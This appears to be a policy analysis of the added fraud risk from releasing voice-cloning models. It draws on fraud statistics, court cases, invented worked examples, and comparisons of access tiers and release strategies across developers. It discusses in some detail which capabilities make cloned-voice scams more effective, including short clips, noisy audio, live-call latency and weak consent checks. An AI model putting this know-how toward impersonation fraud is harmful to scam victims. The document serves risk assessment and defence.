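Let F(t) be the share of a population with at least t seconds of usable public speech. Speech is usable if a stranger can find it, tell who is talking, and get a clear enough recording of that person. If the best existing model needs t₁ seconds and a new one needs only t₂, the share of people newly exposed is:

F(t₂) − F(t₁)

In an invented example, two towns have a million adults each. Many people in Town A post videos of themselves talking, while most people in Town B can be heard only in a short greeting or a few words in someone else's video.

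| Audio threshold | Town A: share exposed | Town A: people newly exposed | Town B: share exposed | Town B: people newly exposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 2% | 20,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 60 seconds | 35% | 330,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| 10 seconds | 55% | 200,000 | 25% | 150,000 |
| 3 seconds | 60% | 50,000 | 60% | 350,000 |

A model that can clone a voice from three seconds of speech exposes 600,000 people in each town. In Town A, most of them were already exposed when models needed 60 seconds, and the drop from 10 seconds to 3 adds only 50,000. In Town B, that same drop adds more people than all the earlier drops combined.

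Further reductions in the amount of speech a model needs expose few additional people once almost everyone with any public speech already has enough to be cloned. If 62 percent of adults in Town A have some usable speech in public, even a model that needed only half a second could expose at most another 20,000 people, because strangers have no recordings of the remaining 38 percent.

There is little survey evidence on how much speech people post. In the survey McAfee published with its 2023 report on voice-cloning scams, 53 percent of adults said they shared their voice online at least once a week. The question was about how often people did this, not how many seconds of speech they left in public, and the figure included voice notes, which a stranger normally can't hear. The AI Downside's *AI Voice-Cloning Scams* (2026), an anonymous blog post, says most people have put their voice online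 but gives no data.

A developer could estimate F directly by recruiting a random sample of adults and, with their permission, counting the seconds of their speech that strangers can find. A sample of 1,000 would be large enough for many purposes. If strangers could find between 3 and 10 seconds of speech for 50 of them, the developer would estimate that 5 percent of adults fall in that range, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. The developer should report the results by age and language, since a group that resembles Town B could go unnoticed in a national average.

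F(t) describes exposure to strangers. A former partner or a colleague may already have minutes of someone's speech in voicemails and private messages, so reducing the amount needed from 10 seconds to 3 may not change what that person can do. The formula also counts the people whose voices a criminal could clone, but the money is usually lost by someone else, such as a grandmother who gets a call from a person imitating her grandson.

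### The six steps of a marginal-risk assessment

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out a method for assessing the added risk of open-weight models. They adapted it from threat modelling, which security engineers use to work out who might attack a system and how. Voice-cloning scams are one of the seven kinds of misuse they consider. The method has six steps:

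1. **Threat identification.** The assessor names the misuse, the people who might commit it, their resources and how they would go about it. "Voice fraud" is too broad, because a lone caller who imitates a grandson and a gang that imitates a chief executive need different skills and different recordings.
2. **Existing risk.** The assessor finds out how much of this harm already occurs without the new model.
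3. **Existing defences.** These include technical measures, laws and ordinary precautions, such as a company rule that two people must approve a large payment.
4. **Evidence of marginal risk.** The assessor compares the new model with existing tools and checks whether it gets past defences that currently work.
5. **Ease of defending against new risks.** Defences can change after a release, so the assessor considers which new ones would help and how quickly people could adopt them.
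6. **Uncertainty and assumptions.** The assessor writes down what the conclusion depends on, such as how fast other models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues used the steps to review one published study for each kind of misuse, and found gaps in six of the seven. For voice cloning they chose a 2019 analysis by Ovadya and Whittlestone. It clearly described the threat and stated its own assumptions, but covered the other four steps only in part, with little direct comparison between open models and other technologies. Kapoor and colleagues point out that a study with such gaps can still be correct, but it does not show on its own that open models add to the risk.

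How much risk a new model adds depends on the baseline the assessor compares it with. For a criminal who can install and run software, the baseline in late 2026 is the best free model. Several open-weight models, including Qwen3-TTS and VoxCPM2, clone a voice from a short clip, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded. For someone without those skills, the baseline is a commercial service, and some of these have weak controls. According to The AI Downside, Consumer Reports assessed six voice-cloning products in 2025 and found that four let users clone a voice after ticking a box to say they had the right to.

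A single release can therefore expose different numbers of people to different criminals. Suppose the new model needs 3 seconds of audio, the best free model also needs 3, and the easiest commercial service needs 10. In Town A, the release exposes nobody new to a criminal who can already run the free model. But if the new model is as easy to use as the commercial service, the release exposes 50,000 more people to a criminal who relies on commercial services.

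A third baseline is a human impostor with no cloning tool. It matters most for frauds in which the victim doesn't know the voice. *Two Florida Men Indicted in Memphis Vishing Scheme* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that a federal grand jury charged two men in November 2026 with posing as bank employees on the telephone. They and others allegedly used a service called M3 to make tens of thousands of calls that appeared to come from the victims' own banks. The report does not mention cloning. Customers rarely know what a particular bank employee sounds like, so a model that cloned voices from one second of audio would add little to this fraud.

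### What the fraud figures measure

Official statistics give an idea of the existing risk, but most cover much more than cloned voices. According to The AI Downside, the US Federal Trade Commission counted about $3.5 billion in losses to impostor scams in 2025, from more than a million reports. That figure includes every method of impersonation, from text messages to callers who use their own voices.

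The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) comes closer. It covers the roughly one million complaints that the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams made up 71 percent of the losses in complaints that mentioned AI. In these scams, criminals use AI to message thousands of people at once, as well as to imitate celebrities in video and audio.

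The AI figure does not describe a separate type of crime. IC3 uses "AI Related" as a label for the tool involved, which it adds to a complaint about another crime, such as extortion. These are the AI-labelled losses in five types of fraud:

| Type of fraud | All reported losses, 2025 | Losses labelled as AI-related | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
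| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Technical support | $2,135 million | $19 million | 0.9% |
| Confidence and romance | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money, and some of them phone as well as email. The confidence category includes "distress" scams, in which a caller pretends to be a relative in trouble.

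The FBI reports more than $5 million in losses to distress scams, which it describes as using voice cloning to imitate a loved one. This is the official figure that comes closest to isolating cloned voices, and it is about 0.6 percent of the AI-related losses and 0.02 percent of all losses reported to IC3. Even if every AI-labelled case of business email compromise and confidence fraud had involved a cloned voice, losses in those two categories would total only $49 million.

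These figures could be far too low. Many victims never report a fraud, and a person who believes a relative called may never learn that the voice was artificial. The FBI argues that AI-labelled losses are a small share of total investment losses because many victims don't realize how much AI is involved. But it could also be that most investment scams don't use AI, or use it only in minor ways, and the complaints don't show which explanation is right. Some victims may also mistake a human impostor on a bad line for an AI voice.

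The Consumer Federation of America tried to correct for under-reporting in a widely quoted estimate, which put losses from AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion for 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The estimate builds on the FBI's data and is about seven times the FBI's AI figure. The federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total, so the federation seems to have assumed that victims under-report AI fraud to the same extent as other fraud. The estimate does not separate voice fraud from other AI-enabled fraud.

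The statistics also can't show a trend. The FBI's comparison of fraud against people over 60 has no AI figures for 2023 or 2024, because IC3 did not record the AI label in those years. In 2025, people over 60 filed 14 percent of the AI-related complaints but reported 39 percent of the losses, or $352 million. These figures cover all uses of AI, so they don't show that older people are especially likely to fall for cloned voices.

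### Court cases and reported frauds

Court cases provide more detail about how criminals use cloned voices, though they are a poor guide to how often it happens. In November 2026, the US Department of Justice's *Three Foreign Nationals Arrested And Charged With Scheme To Use Super Intelligence* announced charges over an alleged $129 million fraud. "Super intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI. According to the indictment, as reported in CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies*, the three men targeted thousands of companies by impersonating executives and lawyers. The alleged victims include hospital systems, a bank and a pet food company.

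The $129 million may include losses from fraud that didn't use cloned voices. According to Bot Mutiny's *Three Men Charged With Using AI to Impersonate CEOs and Lawyers* (2026), the official announcement refers to imitated "voices or images" and doesn't name the tools. The charges are unproven, but if they are true, this one group took more than four times as much as was lost in all the AI-related business email compromise reported to IC3 in 2025. Some of the difference arises because the alleged fraud ran from 2024 to 2026 and had victims outside the United States. The rest may reflect cases that the FBI's label misses.

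In a smaller case, a Florida man used AI to impersonate a popular online streamer and tricked the creators of a cryptocurrency into paying for a fake endorsement (Phillips, 2026, *Florida man who used AI to impersonate popular online streamer*). They lost about $260,000. He cloned the streamer's voice and was sentenced to 47 months in prison, according to Basis Desk's *Florida Man Sentenced in $260K AI Crypto Scam* (2026).

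A model that needed less audio would probably have made no difference in that case. A popular streamer has many hours of speech online, enough for the models of 2018. Chief executives who speak at conferences and on investor calls are in a similar position. A model that needs only three seconds of audio mainly exposes people with very little public speech, so it is most relevant to frauds that imitate private individuals, such as distress scams.

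One report does link such a fraud to a short clip. *AI Voice Cloning Scams Are Now Draining As Much As $635,000* (Saleem, 2026) describes a warning from authorities in China that criminals can clone a friend's or relative's voice from 5 seconds of audio, and that some victims have lost as much as 4.3 million yuan (about $635,000). The article does not explain how anyone knows the clips' length, or state whether the victim who lost the most heard a voice cloned from 5 seconds of speech.

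We can learn little about voice cloning from the number of scam prosecutions. In *Justice Department Announces Largest-Ever Crackdown on Scammers* (2026), the US Department of Justice reported action in more than 400 cases against more than 800 defendants since March 2026, but those cases cover all kinds of scam.

| Figure | Amount | What it covers | Isolates cloned voices? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC, 2025 | About $3.5 billion | All impostor scams | No |
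| FBI, AI-related, 2025 | $893 million | Complaints that mention any use of AI | No |
| FBI, distress scams, 2025 | Over $5 million | Callers posing as relatives in trouble | Nearly |
| Consumer Federation of America, 2025 | $6.3 billion | An estimate for all AI-enabled fraud | No |
| New York indictment, 2024 to 2026 | About $129 million | Alleged imitation of voices or images | No |
| Florida streamer case | About $260,000 | One fraud that used a cloned voice | Yes |

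Even a perfect count of losses to cloned voices would not equal the harm that cloning adds. Callers posed as grandchildren in trouble long before voice cloning, and some of the people who lost money to cloned voices in 2025 would have paid a human impostor. To measure the added harm, a researcher would have to compare how often the same kind of call succeeds with and without a clone.

### Does a new model add anything if similar ones are free?

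Developers can argue that a new release adds no risk because criminals already have similar tools. The argument is strongest when a free model has the same audio threshold as the new one, so that the exposure formula gives F(3) − F(3) = 0. Withholding the new model would then protect no one, because a criminal could download the old one, run it unsupervised on a private computer, and keep it indefinitely. The fraud cases also offer some support, since the bank callers apparently needed no clone and a lot of the streamer's recorded speech was already available.

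A new model can add risk even when an existing tool does the same thing, if few people could use that tool well. Kapoor and colleagues find considerable added risk from open image models that create sexual images of real people without consent. Photoshop could already produce such images, but the new models let people without editing skills make them of a specific person. By contrast, Kapoor and colleagues judge that open models add little risk when attackers use them to find software flaws, because automated tools for this have existed for years and defenders can use the new models too.

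Voice cloning in 2026 falls between the two examples. Free models can already imitate a specific person, so another model with this ability repeats an existing risk. But it can still add risk in ways that the minimum amount of recorded speech it needs doesn't measure.

#### Ease of use

A free model may require someone to install software, choose settings and discard failed attempts. If a new model does the same through a simple app, more people can use it, even if it needs just as much recorded speech. A developer can measure the difference by giving people without technical training an hour with each tool and recordings of consenting speakers. If 10 of 50 produce a convincing clone with the free model and 40 of 50 do so with the new one, many more criminals could use the new model.

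#### Noisy recordings

A model that works better on noisy recordings makes more of people's public speech usable, which raises F(t) at the same t. Suppose 55 percent of adults in Town A have 10 seconds of clean speech, and another 15 percent have 10 seconds only with background music or street noise. A new model that still needs 10 seconds but works despite the noise would expose 150,000 more people. That is three times as many as a model that still needs clean speech but lowers the threshold from 10 seconds to 3.

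How much a new model adds to the risk from noisy recordings depends on the kind of noise. Many open models already handle ordinary background noise well, so another that does the same adds little. But all the models that Jin and colleagues tested did worse when there was a second voice in the background. A model that solved this problem could clone voices from group videos and recordings made in crowded rooms.

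#### Live conversation

Some tools can produce a convincing recorded message but respond too slowly for a telephone call. A listener who asks a question and hears nothing for five seconds is likely to become suspicious. A model that responds within a normal pause removes that clue and makes Barrington and colleagues' suggestion to keep a suspicious caller talking less useful. The developer should compare the new model's delay with that of existing tools, including voice conversion, and test whether listeners accept the clone during a conversation as well as in a recorded clip.

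#### Language coverage

A threshold measured in English may not apply to other languages. For example, if no free model can produce convincing Turkish, Turkish speakers are not yet exposed to convincing clones in their own language, however much speech they post. A new model that needs 3 seconds of speech in both languages might add no risk for English speakers but expose F(3) of the Turkish-speaking population. Saygili and colleagues' tests of cloning English recordings into Turkish suggest that models can differ widely in how well they handle different languages.

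#### Scale

A model that is cheaper or faster to run lets a criminal make more attempts. The FBI describes investment scams in which AI helps criminals hold thousands of different conversations, which suggests that scale can matter more than how well the AI imitates anyone. In a distress scam, however, the criminal also has to find a relative to call and a way to receive the money, so halving the cost of generating speech might barely change the number of calls.

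### Comparing the sources of added risk

A simple model puts these effects in the same units. Expected annual losses are the number of people exposed (E), multiplied by the number of attempts per exposed person (a), the share of attempts that succeed (s) and the average loss (L):

losses = E × a × s × L

The following example, again with invented numbers, is set in Town A and assumes a baseline model that needs 10 seconds of clean speech. Criminals make one attempt a year for every 1,000 people exposed, 2 percent of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $10,000.

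| Release | People exposed | Attempts | Success rate | Annual losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 550,000 | 550 | 2% | $110,000 |
| Threshold falls to 3 seconds | 600,000 | 600 | 2% | $120,000 |
| Same threshold, handles noise | 700,000 | 700 | 2% | $140,000 |
| Same threshold, works in live calls | 550,000 | 550 | 3% | $165,000 |
| Same threshold, easier to use | 550,000 | 1,100 | 2% | $220,000 |

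With these numbers, the lower threshold adds $10,000 a year in losses, while the easier tool adds $110,000 without lowering the threshold. Under different assumptions, the lower threshold could add more than the easier tool. In Town B, for example, lowering the threshold from 10 seconds to 3 would multiply the number of people exposed by 2.4, and losses would more than double.

Some of the additional losses would have happened anyway. Suppose criminals would have made half of the 550 extra attempts in their own voices without the easier tool, and 1 percent of those 275 calls would have succeeded. Victims would then have lost $27,500 without the release, so the net increase in losses is $82,500. The calculation also assumes that the average person is as likely a target after the release as before. If the newly exposed people have poorer relatives or are harder to trace, the lower threshold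 adds even less.

A developer can seldom measure all four factors. Tests with consenting speakers can show how the new model changes the number of people exposed, the skill required and how often listeners believe the clone. But the number of attempts depends on criminals' decisions, which the developer cannot observe in a laboratory. A range for each factor therefore reflects the uncertainty better than a single estimate. If the conclusion changes anywhere within those ranges, the developer should report that.

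### What the availability argument leaves out

If a new model is so similar to a free one that it gives criminals nothing new, it probably gives legitimate users little as well. A developer who advertises a model as faster, simpler and better with noisy recordings can't assume these improvements help only honest customers. Some improvements do help one group more than the other. Better singing, for example, would help musicians but be of little use to someone imitating a relative on the telephone.

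Small additions can also accumulate. If ten developers each release a model that raises expected losses by 3 percent over the previous one, each can fairly call the added risk small, but together they raise expected losses by about 34 percent (1.03¹⁰ ≈ 1.34). A developer can compare the new model with the current baseline to estimate what this release adds, and with a fixed baseline, such as the best free model from two years earlier, to estimate how much all releases since then have added.

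Kapoor and colleagues also recommend comparing an open release with a more restricted one, such as a hosted service, and not just with the current situation. They warn against assuming that the restricted version is safe, since its safeguards may fail. Even if a new model adds little to what criminals can already do with free tools, an open release could still add more risk than a hosted release of the same model.

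The availability argument holds when the new model does no better than the baseline in a direct comparison that covers ease of use, noisy audio, live calls, languages and cost. Showing that both need the same amount of recorded speech is not enough to establish this.

### Defences and assumptions

The most useful defences against voice fraud don't depend on recognizing a clone. The AI Downside recommends hanging up and calling the person back on a known number, or agreeing on a family code word. A company can require a second employee to confirm any large payment. These precautions work equally well against a human impostor, a clone made from an hour of speech and one made from 3 seconds, so a new model does not directly weaken them.

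Existing defences, such as hanging up or asking for a family code word, depend on people using them. A frightened parent may not hang up, especially if the caller answers questions naturally in a familiar voice. A developer assessing these defences should therefore consider how many people use them. If nine in ten families had a code word and used it, a more convincing clone would add much less harm than if one in ten did.

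New defences also take time. A bank that relies on voice checks may need months to replace them, and a developer can reduce the added risk by giving the bank early warning and samples of the new model's speech. This matters most for open weights, because the developer can't correct released copies if a defence proves inadequate.

The final step is to list the assumptions, starting with those that could change the result. The threshold is uncertain. The listening test in the worked example estimated it at 15 seconds, with a confidence interval of 10 to 21. If 48 percent of Town A has at least 21 seconds of usable speech, the number of people exposed could be between 480,000 and 550,000. That range of 70,000 is larger than the 50,000 people added if the threshold drops from 10 seconds to 3. Other assumptions concern how much speech people post, what share of fraud victims report, and which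 free models are likely to appear over the next year. If a developer expects a free model of equal quality within three months, the release mostly makes the same risk arrive sooner.

Kapoor and colleagues caution that their method alone is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It does not weigh benefits against risks, account for what is lost by withholding a model, or cover kinds of misuse that nobody has thought of. For example, none of the six steps includes the benefit to someone who has lost their voice and has only a few seconds of it on an old video.

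## Choosing who gets access

An access tier is a level of availability, from use inside the developer's company to open weights that anyone can download. The tier determines who can clone voices with a new model and what the developer can do if some of those people turn out to be criminals. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can close an account or switch off cloning altogether, but it can't do either once it has published the weights.

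### Seven access tiers

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, divides generative model release into six levels: fully closed, staged release, a hosted website, an API (an interface that lets other software use the model), downloadable weights, and full openness, which includes the training data. Outsiders can better audit and study a more open system, but its developer has less control over misuse.

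Voice cloning needs slightly different access levels, because a developer can offer the same model with or without cloning. Solaiman's scheme assigns the same level to a website that reads text in 20 ready-made voices and to one that copies any voice a visitor uploads, although only the second lets a visitor imitate someone they know.

| Tier | What outsiders can do | What the developer still controls | Can the developer reverse it? |
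|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished | Nothing | Everything, unless someone steals or leaks the weights | Yes |
| Paper only | Read how the model works and hear samples | The model itself, but not the versions others build from the paper | No, because the method is public |
| Trusted partners | Clone voices under a contract | The choice of partners, their permitted uses and monitoring | Yes |
| Preset voices only | Generate speech in voices the developer has chosen | The list of voices, accounts and monitoring | Yes |
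| Cloning with verified consent | Clone a voice after showing that the speaker agrees | The consent check, accounts, regions and monitoring | Yes |
| Open self-service cloning | Clone a voice after signing up | Accounts, usage limits and monitoring | Yes |
| Open weights | Run, change and copy the model on their own computers | Future versions and the wording of the licence | No |

"Yes" means the developer can stop further use. The developer can't recall speech people have already generated or recover money a victim has already sent.

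In a staged release, the developer releases a model in steps and checks for problems at each one. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way in 2019, publishing four sizes of the model over nine months while it and outside partners studied the risks. Stability AI tried something similar in 2022 with the image generator Stable Diffusion, offering it on a website before publishing the weights. Solaiman reports that someone leaked the weights 12 days later. A developer can therefore reverse a stage only while the weights stay secure.

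The leak also matters for how a developer should work with partners. Solaiman considers limiting downloads to approved people unreliable, because they can pass on the files or their passwords. Once partners have the weights, the developer has to trust each of them indefinitely, but it can cut off partners who only send text to its servers and get speech back.

### What it takes to use a released model

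In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish release, which makes a model available, from access, which depends on whether people can use it in practice. For access, they consider the hardware and money needed to run a model, the skill needed to use it, and what it can do, such as which languages it covers.

For large language models, the cost of hardware limits who can use open weights. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at its original precision takes about a dozen data-centre processors costing at least $300,000. Voice models are far smaller. Pocket TTS, which the French laboratory Kyutai released in January 2026, has 100 million parameters, about one four-thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B. *Meet Pocket TTS* (Harvey, 2026) reports that it runs on a laptop and clones a voice from 5 seconds of audio.

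Publishing the weights of a small voice model thus lets almost anyone who can install the software clone a voice. The remaining barrier is skill, but a third party can remove it by building a simple app around the weights, so developers who publish weights can't assume that only technically skilled people will use them. Solaiman and colleagues describe how apps built on image models let people, including minors, make sexual images of others without their consent.

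### OpenAI's staged release of Voice Engine

OpenAI has moved voice cloning through several tiers of access over four years. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024), the company developed Voice Engine in late 2022 and at first used it only internally. In the summer of 2023 it began showing the model to policymakers. That September it used Voice Engine for spoken conversations in ChatGPT, and in November it released an API with six preset voices.

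Each preset voice in the API was cloned from a 15-second recording by a professional actor. The public could therefore hear what the model could do more than a year before OpenAI let ordinary business customers add voices of their own. Withholding that function kept the model from imitating anyone who had not agreed, but still let developers build products that read text aloud.

OpenAI began testing custom voices with a small group of partners in late 2023 and announced the tests in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* on 29 March 2024. The partners had to get explicit consent from each speaker and tell listeners that the voice was artificial, and they could not let their own users create voices. OpenAI also watermarked the speech and monitored how partners used the model. It said it was not releasing the model widely because of the risk of misuse, and noted that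 2024 was an election year. It added that any broad release should check that speakers knowingly add their voices and should block voices too similar to those of prominent people.

In December 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access to the feature, now called Custom Voices, but only for "eligible customers". That restriction still applies. OpenAI asks customers to contact its sales team, and the speaker has to record a set sentence giving consent. The same person must also provide the recording from which the model copies the voice, which can last up to 60 seconds and must contain at least five seconds of speech. Each organisation can create at most 20 voices.

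Customers who don't need a particular person's voice can describe the voice they want in writing, for example as warm and unhurried with an Irish accent, and have the model generate it. OpenAI offers this to all API customers and does not ask for a recording. This option meets many of the needs of companies that want a distinctive voice for their products, so fewer customers need cloning.

### Research that Microsoft and Meta published without the models

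Microsoft and Meta published their research but withheld the models. Microsoft described VALL-E in January 2023 and did not release it because of the potential for misuse, according to SiliconANGLE (2023). That June, Meta published a paper and audio samples for Voicebox, but neither the model nor its code. Voicebox can generate speech in a given voice and replace badly recorded words. The Independent noted that Meta cited "misuse and unintended harm" without pointing to specific harms. Without knowing which harms Meta had in mind, outsiders cannot judge when the danger has passed.

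In 2024, Microsoft said on its project page, *VALL-E Family*, that it had no plans to put VALL-E 2 into a product or give the public more access to it. The page warns that the model could be used to fool voice identification or impersonate a particular speaker. Microsoft adds that anyone using the model on real people's voices would need a way to confirm that the speaker approves and a detector for the model's speech. Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* reports that Microsoft withheld the model because of the risk of misuse.

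Publishing a paper gives less protection than keeping the work secret. According to Solaiman, a technical paper with training details makes a model easier to copy. The VALL-E paper described the design and the amount of training data, so another laboratory with enough speech and computing power could attempt its own version. But outside researchers could not run Microsoft's model to check its results or look for weaknesses.

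### Open releases that restricted cloning

Microsoft instead published its model, VibeVoice, on 25 August 2025. VibeVoice is a text-to-speech model that can generate up to 90 minutes of conversation between as many as four speakers. Microsoft withdrew the code 11 days later, on 5 September, because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent" (*VibeVoice*, 2025). It did not describe those uses.

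The withdrawal came too late to restore control. According to the notes to a public copy of the release, someone had saved the largest version the day before. In an early notice, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it would keep the project disabled until it was confident that out-of-scope use was "no longer possible", but no developer can be confident of that once strangers have copies. Microsoft has since reworded its notice and still links to the weights of a smaller version. In December 2025 it released another small model, for live speech, with a selection of ready-made voices.

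In July 2025, Kyutai (2025) published the weights of a text-to-speech model that takes its voice from a 10-second sample, but withheld the component that turns a sample into a speaker embedding, citing consent as the reason. It instead gave users embeddings for hundreds of voices and let them donate recordings of their own. In the notes to the model, *tts 1.6b en fr*, Kyutai says it preferred this restriction to a watermark, partly because users can easily switch off a watermark in an open model.

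This design combines open weights with preset voices. Researchers can study how the model produces speech, and companies can run it privately, but a newcomer can't use it to clone a relative's voice. The protection lasts only until someone builds a substitute for the missing component. It also depends on the developer's later choices. About six months after withholding the component, Kyutai released Pocket TTS, which it says can clone the voice in any audio sample when run on a user's own computer.

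Other developers have released cloning models without such a restriction. Alibaba published the weights of Qwen3-TTS in January 2026, and VoxCPM2 is also free to download. Alibaba can improve the next version of Qwen3-TTS, but it cannot see whose voices people clone with the version it has already released.

### Cloning as a service

Google launched Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS on 23 September 2026. *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the service copies a voice from a 30-second sample after the voice's owner records a statement of consent. The service checks that both recordings come from the same speaker, then adds a watermark and a digital record of origin to the cloned speech.

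Google's voice cloning is reportedly unavailable in the European Economic Area (the European Union, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Actu Alt Plus' *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026) adds the United Kingdom, Switzerland, India, Illinois and Texas, and notes that Google gives no reason. Loupia's *Gemini 3.8* (2026) also reports that Google excluded Europe. People in France can still use preset voices and design new ones from written descriptions, so Google offers different levels of access to the same model in different places.

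ElevenLabs lets customers sign up online and start generating speech. Staniszewski and Dabkowski (2026) announced the company's latest model on 28 September 2026 in *Introducing Eleven v4, our most emotive model*. They promise clones that match the original voice more closely than before, and a faster version that usually begins speaking after about 150 milliseconds, quick enough for a live conversation.

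xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, mixes self-service with contracts. According to xAI's *Custom Voices*, teams in the United States, except in Illinois, can create up to 30 voices in its web console for free. Only customers with an enterprise contract can create them automatically through the API. An API request requires nothing but an audio file, so any proof of consent has to come from the contract or from another step. xAI accepts clips of any length up to 120 seconds and recommends at least 90.

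A cap on the number of voices does more to limit large-scale fraud than a minimum clip length. Criminals who want to imitate the relatives of a thousand people need a thousand voices, even if each takes only three seconds of audio. But an xAI team that reaches its limit can delete one voice and create another, so the cap restricts only how many voices the team holds at once. To limit how many people a team can imitate in a year, a service would have to count deleted voices too.

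### Withholding a model to buy time

If a new model is much better than anything criminals have, keeping it private gives banks and families time to prepare. Banks may need months to replace their voice checks, and families need to hear about code words before they get a fraudulent call. The developer can still release the model later. OpenAI, for example, was still restricting access to Voice Engine in 2024 when it called for banks to phase out voice authentication.

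However, people seldom prepare for a danger they haven't seen. A bank has little reason to replace a system that still works, and researchers can't train a detector on speech from a model they can't use. Published samples don't solve this because, as Solaiman points out, developers may cherry-pick them.

A developer can answer much of this objection by sharing evidence without sharing the model. It can give banks and detector developers a large, randomly chosen set of clones of consenting speakers, and let an outside evaluator use the model on the developer's servers to measure how much recorded speech it needs to clone a voice. OpenAI's briefings for policymakers were a step in this direction. A developer that withholds its model and does none of this slows down defenders as well as criminals.

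Delaying a model's release deprives people who could have used it. One of OpenAI's partners, a neuroscience institute in Rhode Island, restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech because of a brain tumour, using the sound from a video she had recorded for a school project. The model could not have helped her if OpenAI had kept it internal, which is a good reason to share a model with trusted partners, whenever suitable ones exist, rather than keep it completely secret.

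### Keeping control through a service

A controlled service can reach most people who have a good reason to clone a voice and still let the developer act on misuse. OpenAI's partners used Voice Engine to translate videos in the speaker's own voice and to give distinct voices to people who can't speak. The developer knows which account made a recording and can close that account, tighten the consent check, or pause cloning in one country during an election. If the rules turn out to be too strict or too lenient, the developer can change them the next day.

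Criminals who don't know how to run a model themselves depend on commercial services, as the comparison of baselines in the previous section showed, and a consent check removes their easiest route. It also protects people from acquaintances who would misuse a website on impulse but would not set up software to do it. The usual complaint is that controls only inconvenience honest customers, because criminals can download a free model. This is partly true of criminals who know how to run one.

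More seriously, the usual consent check excludes some of the people with the most to gain. OpenAI now requires the speaker to read a set sentence, and the request fails if the wording differs at all. Microsoft's cloning service requires speakers to say aloud their name and the name of the company that will use their voice. Someone who has already lost the ability to speak can't do either, even if their family has kept many old recordings.

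The developer can fix this by adding a second route through trusted partners. A hospital or a speech therapist can confirm who the patient is and that the patient agrees, so the patient can consent without having to speak. The developer can hold the hospital responsible if it abuses the arrangement. This route takes staff time and won't help a patient with no participating clinic nearby.

Controlled services also concentrate power in a few companies, which decide who is eligible and may change their decisions. These companies also hold sensitive recordings. OpenAI offers some customers an arrangement in which it keeps none of their data, but this is incompatible with creating a voice. Independent audits and a right of appeal would reduce these problems, although customers would still depend on the company.

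Open self-service cloning without a proper consent check is the hardest of the seven tiers to justify. It makes cloning available to as many unskilled criminals as an app can reach, without offering the privacy or independence of open weights. Its advantage over verified consent is convenience, but a speaker who is present can pass the check in a few seconds by reading one sentence aloud. The check mostly hinders customers who want to clone someone who is absent. Those with good reasons, such as restoring an old recording for a documentary, could apply separately.

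### Publishing the weights

Open weights let people use a model without asking its developer, so anyone can test it and publish the results. Jin and colleagues compared 18 open models on noisy recordings and different accents, but nobody outside Microsoft could have added VALL-E 2 to such a test. Much of what is known about how cloning fails comes from models that researchers could run themselves.

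Running a model locally also protects privacy, since the recordings can stay on the user's computer. Solaiman and colleagues add that local users always have the same version and don't depend on an outside company. This matters a great deal to people who speak through a clone of their own voice every day, because a service could raise its prices, change how the voice sounds or shut down. Open weights would also help patients in the United Kingdom, where Google reportedly doesn't offer cloning.

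Speakers of less common languages may benefit as well. A company has little commercial reason to support a language with 50,000 speakers, but a university or volunteers can fine-tune an open model on recordings they have collected. Solaiman and colleagues point out that fine-tuning takes little data and computing power compared with training a new model.

The main objection to publishing weights is that it is permanent and gives everyone the same freedoms. People can run the model privately without being monitored, and can remove filters and watermarks. Opponents can also argue that controlled access could provide many of the benefits. Through OpenAI's partner programme, for example, the health technology company Dimagi used Voice Engine to give community health workers feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, an informal mixed language spoken in Kenya.

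Supporters can reply that Dimagi could help those workers only because OpenAI had selected it. This argument is strong for a language group or clinic that no company has chosen. It is weaker for research, because a developer could let approved researchers run tests on its servers and publish whatever they find. It is weaker still for a new English model that only does what free models already do.

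The objection also weakens when good free models already exist, because refusing to publish one more won't remove those. The best candidates for open weights are models whose improvements mostly help legitimate users. For example, a model might read an entire audiobook more consistently than other models, but need just as much reference audio and handle noise and live calls no better. Releasing it would help people who make audiobooks for blind readers, but would be of little use to someone making a 30-second scam call. For models that improve cloning itself, Kyutai's 2025 design is a reasonable compromise, because Kyutai released the speech generator but withheld the part that copies new voices.

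### Whether delay worked

One way to test the case for withholding is to compare the dates of the restricted models with those of comparable open ones. The result depends on which open models count as comparable. XTTS-v2, which clones a voice from a short clip, was free to download by the end of 2024, but its clones were much less convincing than Qwen3-TTS's in the test by Baroudi and colleagues. The table uses both models as markers.

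| What the developer withheld | When | Time until XTTS-v2 (end of 2024 at the latest) | Time until Qwen3-TTS (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning with Voice Engine | Late 2022 | Up to about 2 years | About 3 years |
| VALL-E | January 2023 | Up to 2 years | 3 years |
| Voicebox | June 2023 | Up to 18 months | 2 years and 7 months |
| VALL-E 2 | 2024 | Less than a year, if any | 1 to 2 years |
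| Kyutai's voice component | July 2025 | None | 6 months |

The public probably waited between one and three years for a free equivalent of the three earliest models. Nobody can narrow this range with a direct comparison, because outsiders can't run the withheld models. Other open models may have matched them before Qwen3-TTS did, which would shorten the times in the last column.

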